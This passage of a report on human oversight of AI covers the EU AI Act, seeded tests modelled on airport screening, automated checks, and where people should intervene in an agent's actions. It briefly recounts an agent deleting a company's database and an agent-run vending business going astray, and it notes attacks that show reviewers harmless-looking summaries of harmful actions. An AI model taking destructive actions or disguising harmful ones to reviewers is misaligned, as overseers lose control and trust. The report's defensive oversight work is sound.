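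Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. The researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how it graded each characteristic.

| Group | Professionals | Effect on gender | Effect on nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
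| No AI | 460 | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair AI | 474 | Preference for women disappeared | Bias did not fall |
| Generic AI | 477 | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. They didn't follow either blindly. Even when the AI graded the first applicant two points above the second, they chose the first only about 55 per cent of the time.

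A weak influence like this is hard to notice. Suppose an AI always recommends the man and reviewers with no other preference choose him 55 per cent of the time. In 12 choices they would pick six or seven men, which looks even-handed, but in 1,000 they would pick about 550 men and 450 women. Someone has to add up the results to see the problem, because it isn't visible in any single decision.

The professionals in this experiment had much of what Article 14 requires. They knew the system's main flaw, could see how it reached each grade, and could overrule it with one click. But most of them would have earned more by following the generic AI, and their task was to pick a good performer rather than to prevent discrimination. A recruiter whose employer had made her responsible for fairness might do better.

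Some professionals in the experiment also overrode the fair AI in favour of the kind of applicant they preferred. Article 14 warns only against the opposite mistake, relying on a system too much, so an employer that trained its recruiters to distrust the software could comply and still make its hiring less fair.

In later interviews, thirteen participants said they saw themselves as representing their employer, weren't willing to challenge its guidelines, and wanted clearer advice on when to override the AI. This suggests that "authority" in Article 26 has to mean more than the technical ability to override the system.

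The European Commission (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination. The practical remedy is to have one person check individual cases and another monitor results across many cases. Gaube and colleagues call the second role systemic oversight, and distinguish it from real-time oversight. In the hiring example, the vendor's instructions could require a monthly comparison of rejection rates for men and women, which the employer would then have to carry out as part of its monitoring.

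The 2026 amendment makes such comparisons easier for sensitive characteristics like ethnic origin. It lets deployers process data about these characteristics where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but it doesn't require them to check for bias.

### Standards that aren't finished

The EU intended technical standards to supply much of the missing detail. Authorities presume that a company complies with the matching part of the Act if it follows a harmonised standard, which is one that the Commission requested and has listed in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026.

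The first harmonised standard for high-risk AI, published in October 2026, covers quality management, and the rest are still in development (Ingenieros.es, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*). The standard on human oversight is a draft, and public comments on it closed on 7 October (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes it as general rather than sector-specific, and as primarily for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. Such a standard could cover how a vendor should design and test a review screen, but it is unlikely to cover how many applications an employer's recruiter can read in a day.

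Outsiders also struggle to follow how the standards bodies reach their decisions. On 27 November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness. This matters because a standard could settle what "effective" oversight means in practice, which is a political as well as a technical question.

The Commission's draft guidelines from May cover which systems are high-risk but not how to meet the requirements, as datalawgy notes in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. Agence Europe reported in *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) that further guidelines on the obligations would follow. In the meantime, companies can use a guide to Article 14 written by Spain's supervisory agency, AESIA, though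 following it doesn't give them the legal presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would.

### Can these rules cope with agents?

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the Act is poorly suited to AI agents. They think the Act tacitly assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes on sale, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company involved has a distinct role. An agent that plans its own steps and uses other software weakens all three assumptions.

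Their opening example is a vending machine that Anthropic's Claude ran as a small business. At the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices, a later version lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Gardhouse and colleagues stress that the failures were a series of bad decisions over a long period, not a single wrong output that someone could have corrected. They conclude that the Act's oversight provisions are ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people.

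A hiring agent could raise the same difficulty. Within minutes it might score an application, send a rejection, delete the file and update a database that another department uses. A stop button would prevent further rejections, but the recruiter might not be able to trace and undo everything the agent had already done.

Responsibility can also be hard to sort out. If one company makes both the agent and the general-purpose model inside it, the Commission's AI Office will usually supervise that company, while a national authority supervises the employer. An investigation into one unfair rejection might therefore need both authorities.

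Article 14 is best read as requiring that people can oversee a system effectively, with measures that match its autonomy, rather than that a person follow every step. Those measures can include spending limits, delays and restricted permissions. The phrase "when technically feasible" applies to building particular measures into the system, and doesn't excuse a provider from the basic duty to make the system overseeable. If nobody can oversee a hiring agent that sends its own rejections, the provider may have to limit it to drafting them.

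This reading is persuasive for an agent with a defined job, because the provider can list what the agent does and restrict its dangerous actions. But the same article requires the five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and a company could cite those words to justify lighter oversight when reviewers are expensive. No court has chosen between these interpretations, because the duty hasn't started to apply.

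The reply doesn't apply to agents outside the high-risk category. Gardhouse and colleagues note that most agents are AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk, because that depends largely on their intended use. The draft guidelines address agentic systems, according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, but they can only interpret the categories already in the Act. Even after December 2027, the Article 14 duty normally wouldn't apply to a coding agent that can delete a company's database in nine seconds.

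## How to test whether human control is real

The AI Act requires effective oversight but doesn't specify how many errors a reviewer must catch. An organisation can measure how many its reviewers actually catch. Airports already do this by inserting pictures of weapons into the X-ray images their staff inspect.

### What to measure

| Measurement | What it covers | How to get it |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Share of harmful actions the reviewer stops | Seeded tests |
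| False-alarm rate | Share of harmless actions the reviewer stops | Have someone recheck the stopped actions at leisure |
| Time to notice | From the start of a problem until a person realises | Introduce a harmless fault without warning |
| Time to stop | From the decision to stop until the activity ends | Unannounced drills |
| Share of actions the operator can undo | Full reversals, including effects on other people | Try the reversals on a copy of the system |
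| Reviewer workload | Cases per hour and minutes per case | Logs from the busiest hour |

The stated time for stopping an AI system covers only part of the delay, because it leaves out how long people take to notice a problem and decide to act. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the models running on the company's research infrastructure. The system stops model output if it goes down itself, which is a sensible fallback, and it halts output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. But if staff take ten minutes to notice a problem and two more to agree on a response, the model could run for more than twelve and a half minutes.

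Even 35 seconds is a long time for a fast agent, since the one that deleted PocketOS's data took only nine seconds. Whether a stop time is short enough therefore depends on what the model can do before it stops. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company also keeps models in sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) during research, which should limit the damage a model can do before it stops.

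The share of actions that can be undone can be misleading if every action counts equally. If an agent makes 99 file edits for every email it sends, its operator might be able to undo 99 per cent of its actions but not the one email, which might contain the customer database. A better test measures the share separately for each type of action and records how long the operator has to undo it.

Workload matters because attention fades, sometimes quickly. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, cites a study in which busy airport screeners' catch rate started to fall after ten minutes and fell faster as the shift went on. The EU limits screeners to 20 minutes of X-ray inspection at a time, though a University of Basel dissertation, *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, notes that little is known about how performance changes over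 time. Organizations should not copy the 20-minute limit for people who approve an agent's actions. They should compare their own reviewers' catch rates early and late in a session, and rotate staff before the rate drops.

### Seeded tests in airport security

The airport version of a seeded test is called threat image projection. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), describe how it worked at one European airport:

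1. The airport keeps a library of about 1,000 X-ray images of bombs, guns, knives and other prohibited items, with each item shown from four angles.
2. Software picks an image at random and projects it into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. It did this for 2.9 per cent of bags.
3. The screener, who knows that tests happen but not when, presses a button on suspecting a prohibited item.
4. The system immediately reveals whether the item was a test. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without it. If it wasn't, staff examine the bag further.
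5. The system records a catch or a miss, and the airport works out each screener's catch rate, often over six months. Under EU rules, screeners who score too low need extra training.

Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these seeded tests, taken by 728 screeners over four years. To check whether the scores reflected real ability, they compared them with results from covert tests, in which the airport sent people through security with real prohibited items. Screeners found 79 per cent of those items, a lower rate than in the seeded tests. But screeners with higher seeded scores also did better in the covert tests, and a score one standard deviation higher was associated with nearly 1.5 times the odds of success. The seeded tests therefore overstated how many real weapons screeners would find, but helped identify the better screeners.

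Testing an individual takes many seeds. In the earlier years, about 100 seeds per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70 per cent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 before a score affects someone's job, which took 214 seeds on average. If an office reviewer checks 50 cases a day and one in 100 is a seed, reaching even 100 seeds would take 200 working days. A small team can pool its results to test the arrangement, but it shouldn't rank its members on a few seeds each.

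The tests also became less informative as screeners improved, because once most of them were catching about 90 per cent of the images, it was hard to tell good screeners from very good ones. Their scores may have risen because they became more skilled or because they came to recognise the pictures. The airport replaced at least a tenth of its test images each year, and Buser and colleagues recommend replacing more of the easy ones.

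Some test images also look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had 51 screeners rate 600 of these images. About a third showed a visual fault or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65 per cent of images projected onto loose items in a tray, but only 8 per cent of those projected onto bags. A screener who learns to spot pasted-in guns will score well without getting better at finding real ones.

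The airport couldn't calculate a false-alarm rate because its count of rejected bags included many that screeners had rejected for ordinary reasons, such as oversized bottles of liquid. Other systems insert complete images of bags, some of them harmless, which lets them measure both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate.

The tests also change the performance they measure. People miss more targets when targets are rare, and the test images make threats seem much more common than they are. This improves security, which is one reason airports use the images, but the catch rate may fall if the tests stop.

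Seeded tests for AI agents can avoid some of these faults. The planted action must look real but do nothing if the reviewer approves it, as in Anthropic's study. Someone other than the reviewer should write the planted actions, preferably based on real incidents, and pair them with similar-looking harmless actions so the test also measures false alarms. Even then, the test covers only the kinds of failure that someone has thought of.

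### An illustration with 2,000 actions a day

Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A person who reviews them all and catches 13.6 per cent of the harmful ones, as Anthropic's testers did, misses about 8.6 a day. Now suppose an automated check reviews the actions first. It catches 89 per cent of the harmful ones, the rate found in the same study, wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the harmless ones, and passes everything it blocks to a person.

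| | Person reviews everything | Person reviews what the check blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Cases for the person | 2,000 | About 29 |
| Share of those cases that are harmful | 0.5% | About 31% |
| Time per case | 15 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Total time | 8.3 hours | 2.4 hours |
| Harmful actions that get through | About 8.6 | 1.1, plus any the person releases |

The 29 cases consist of 8.9 harmful actions and 19.9 harmless ones. The reviewer spends 20 times as long on each case and still finishes in less than a third of the time. Nearly a third of the cases deserve an objection, so the reviewer also has a good reason to keep looking. If the reviewer upholds 80 per cent of the justified blocks, about 2.9 harmful actions get through each day.

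This depends heavily on the check's false-alarm rate. If the rate were 5 per cent instead of 1, the reviewer would get about 108 cases, only 8 per cent of them harmful, and would need nine hours to review them. That is longer than it would take to review every case for 15 seconds, and the reviewer would probably start to hurry.

The check misses 1.1 harmful actions a day, or about 400 a year, and the reviewer never sees them. Random sampling would hardly help, because a reviewer who also examined 29 of the actions the check had allowed would find a missed harmful one only about once every two months. Running seeded actions through the check would show much faster how often it misses harmful ones. The organisation also needs restricted permissions and ways to undo actions, to limit the harm from those the check misses in real use.

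### What a clean record proves

Organisations usually wait for a system to build a good record before they loosen human review, but a short record proves little. By the rule of three, if a system makes no errors in n cases, we can be 95 per cent confident only that its error rate is below about 3/n.

If the true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of n cases in a row without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5 per cent when np is about 3, so any error rate above 3/n would have made an error-free run unlikely.

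| Clean cases in a row | The error rate could still be as high as | Errors in the next 100,000 cases at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 600 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower. But an organisation that relaxes review after 100 clean cases, about the number in the first stage of Utah's acne pilot, has ruled out only an error rate above 3 per cent. A 3 per cent error rate may be acceptable for a skin cream, but if an error could kill someone, even one in 10,000 may be too many, and ruling out that rate would take 30,000 clean cases.

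To count as clean, a case must also contain no errors, including ones that reviewers missed. If reviewers catch only a share c of the errors, the upper limit on the error rate rises to about 3/(nc), where n is the number of cases. If reviewers who catch half of all errors find none in 500 cases, the limit is 1.2 per cent. If they catch only 13.6 per cent of errors, it is 4.4 per cent. An organisation therefore needs to know its reviewers' catch rate before it can interpret the system's record.

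A busy agent can take 30,000 actions in about two weeks, but checking them properly, at five minutes each, would take 2,500 hours. The checked actions also have to resemble the ones the agent will take later. Thousands of harmless file edits provide almost no evidence about whether the agent deletes databases safely. The count should restart when there is a new model or a new kind of task.

Staged autonomy therefore works best for errors that are common enough to show up in the system's record and mild enough to tolerate while that record builds up. For rare, severe harm, the organisation can instead test the system in simulations where the dangerous situation comes up often, and keep hard limits on the worst actions however good the record looks.

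### When adding a person makes things worse

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested whether a person and an AI together do better than either alone. It combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had each measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations on average, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.23 (95 per cent interval 0.07 to 0.39). The results varied a great deal between experiments and depended heavily on which was more accurate to begin with. When people were more accurate, the combination beat them by 0.46, but when the AI was more accurate, adding a person lowered its performance by 0.54.

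Vaccaro and colleagues compare two tasks from one set of experiments. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time and people alone 55 per cent. Together they were right 69 per cent of the time, four points lower than the AI alone. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people scored 81 per cent, and together they reached 90. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI when it is right. In over 95 per cent of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision.

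These averages mostly describe ordinary accuracy, whereas human oversight is often meant to prevent a few disasters. A person who slightly lowers overall accuracy could still be worth having if they reliably catch the errors that matter most, but an organisation should have evidence that they do.

Later work suggests that people could learn to work better with AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. Only ten had a condition where participants learned the right answers, and a typical participant did 30 trials in one session with no practice. When people got explanations from the AI but no feedback, the human and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When people got both explanations and feedback, the pair did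 0.30 better, though the interval ran from 0.18 worse to 0.48 better.

None of the experiments deliberately varied the feedback, so the difference may have other causes. But it is consistent with the airport procedure, in which screeners learn immediately whether they caught a test. Most people who oversee AI rarely find out whether they were right, and seeded tests could give them that feedback.

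People can also contribute more when they form their own view before seeing the AI's. According to Berger and colleagues, the gains from statistically combining independent human and AI judgements are well documented. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a similar advantage across more than 40,000 diagnoses. The advantage arose because doctors and AI systems made different errors, which partly cancelled out.

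Adding a person is most likely to do harm when the AI is more accurate than the person, the person has the final say, and nothing helps them tell its good answers from its bad ones. One remedy is to let the person stop any action the system would allow, but require a second opinion before they release one it has blocked. The person then can't lower the catch rate alone, though false alarms will rise.

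### Two frameworks from 2026

Two groups published general guidance on oversight in 2026. Gaube and colleagues start with the overseer. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and describe three increasingly demanding ways a person can achieve this: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, or working with it so well that the two outperform either alone. The meta-analysis suggests that few arrangements should rely on the third.

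Gaube and colleagues then ask what the overseer needs. To monitor a system, a person must have the right information, notice the important parts and interpret them correctly. To intervene, the person needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and a practical action to take at that moment. They turned these points into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two people shared responsibility for oversight in a way that could lead each to rely on the other.

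Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) produced the Singapore Consensus, a report on AI safety research with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, and a companion report with ten principles for managing agents. The principle on human oversight calls for human decisions at defined points, because nobody can approve every action of an agent that works through long chains of steps. These points are chosen according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. The operator can relax the approvals as the agent proves reliable, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". The report also cites Singapore government guidance on four triggers for approval: high stakes, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and boundaries set by the user.

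People should also be able to pause, redirect or stop an agent and undo its actions, using controls that the agent can't tamper with. They can respond gradually, by slowing the agent down or cutting off its access to sensitive resources before shutting it off completely.

The Singapore principles are more useful for deciding where an agent should stop and ask a person, and the template by Gaube and colleagues is better for checking whether that person can do the job. Using only the Singapore principles is risky because an agent's record looks better than it is when reviewers miss errors. Neither framework sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch or a required number of error-free cases, so an organisation has to choose its own.

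Bengio and colleagues also point out that reviewers can become targets. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attacks that wear reviewers down with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions. Seeded tests should therefore include some planted actions with reassuring descriptions.

### Choosing the intervention point

An organisation can use these measurements to decide, for each type of action, where a person should come in:

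1. Sort the agent's actions by type, and write down the worst plausible result of each.
2. Work out the time available. If the action can wait, a person can approve it first. If it can't, compare the time before serious harm with the slowest times to notice, decide and stop from the drills. If people are too slow, use hard limits and an automatic safe fallback, and have people set them in advance.
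3. Check whether the operator can undo the action, and for how long. Let easily reversible actions go ahead and review them afterwards. Hold irreversible ones for approval, or add a delay during which someone can cancel them.
4. Run a seeded test to see whether reviewers can tell harmful actions from harmless ones. If they can't, give them better information, move the decision to the plan or the limits, or don't let the agent take that action.
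5. Multiply the number of cases at the busiest time by the minutes each one needs. Waymo's backlog during the San Francisco blackout shows why an average day is a poor guide. If there isn't enough staff time, filter the cases with an automated check or slow the agent down, but don't shorten the reviews.
6. Repeat the tests after every significant change, and tighten review again if the results get worse.

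Suppose an online shop uses an agent for customer service. The volumes here are invented.

| Action | Time and reversibility | Ease of checking | Daily volume | Where a person comes in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a delivery question | Customer is waiting; a correction usually fixes a mistake | Easy | 1,500 | Reviews a sample afterwards |
| Refund up to $50 | Can wait briefly; hard to recover the money | Easy | 300 | Sets a daily cap on the total and reviews a sample |
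| Refund over $500 | Can wait a day; hard to recover the money | Easy with the order record | 10 | Approves each one |
| Block a suspicious payment | Must happen in seconds; the shop can reverse it | Slow | 100 | Handles customers' appeals |
| Delete a customer's account | Can wait; permanent | Hard to tell whether the request is genuine | 20 | Handles objections during a 30-day delay |

Account deletion is permanent, so it needs a check. The shop gets a better one by messaging the customer and waiting 30 days before it erases anything than by asking an employee to approve each request. The customer knows whether they asked for the deletion. An employee has time to review the 20 requests that come in each day, but can't tell from the request alone whether it came from the customer or from someone who stole their password.
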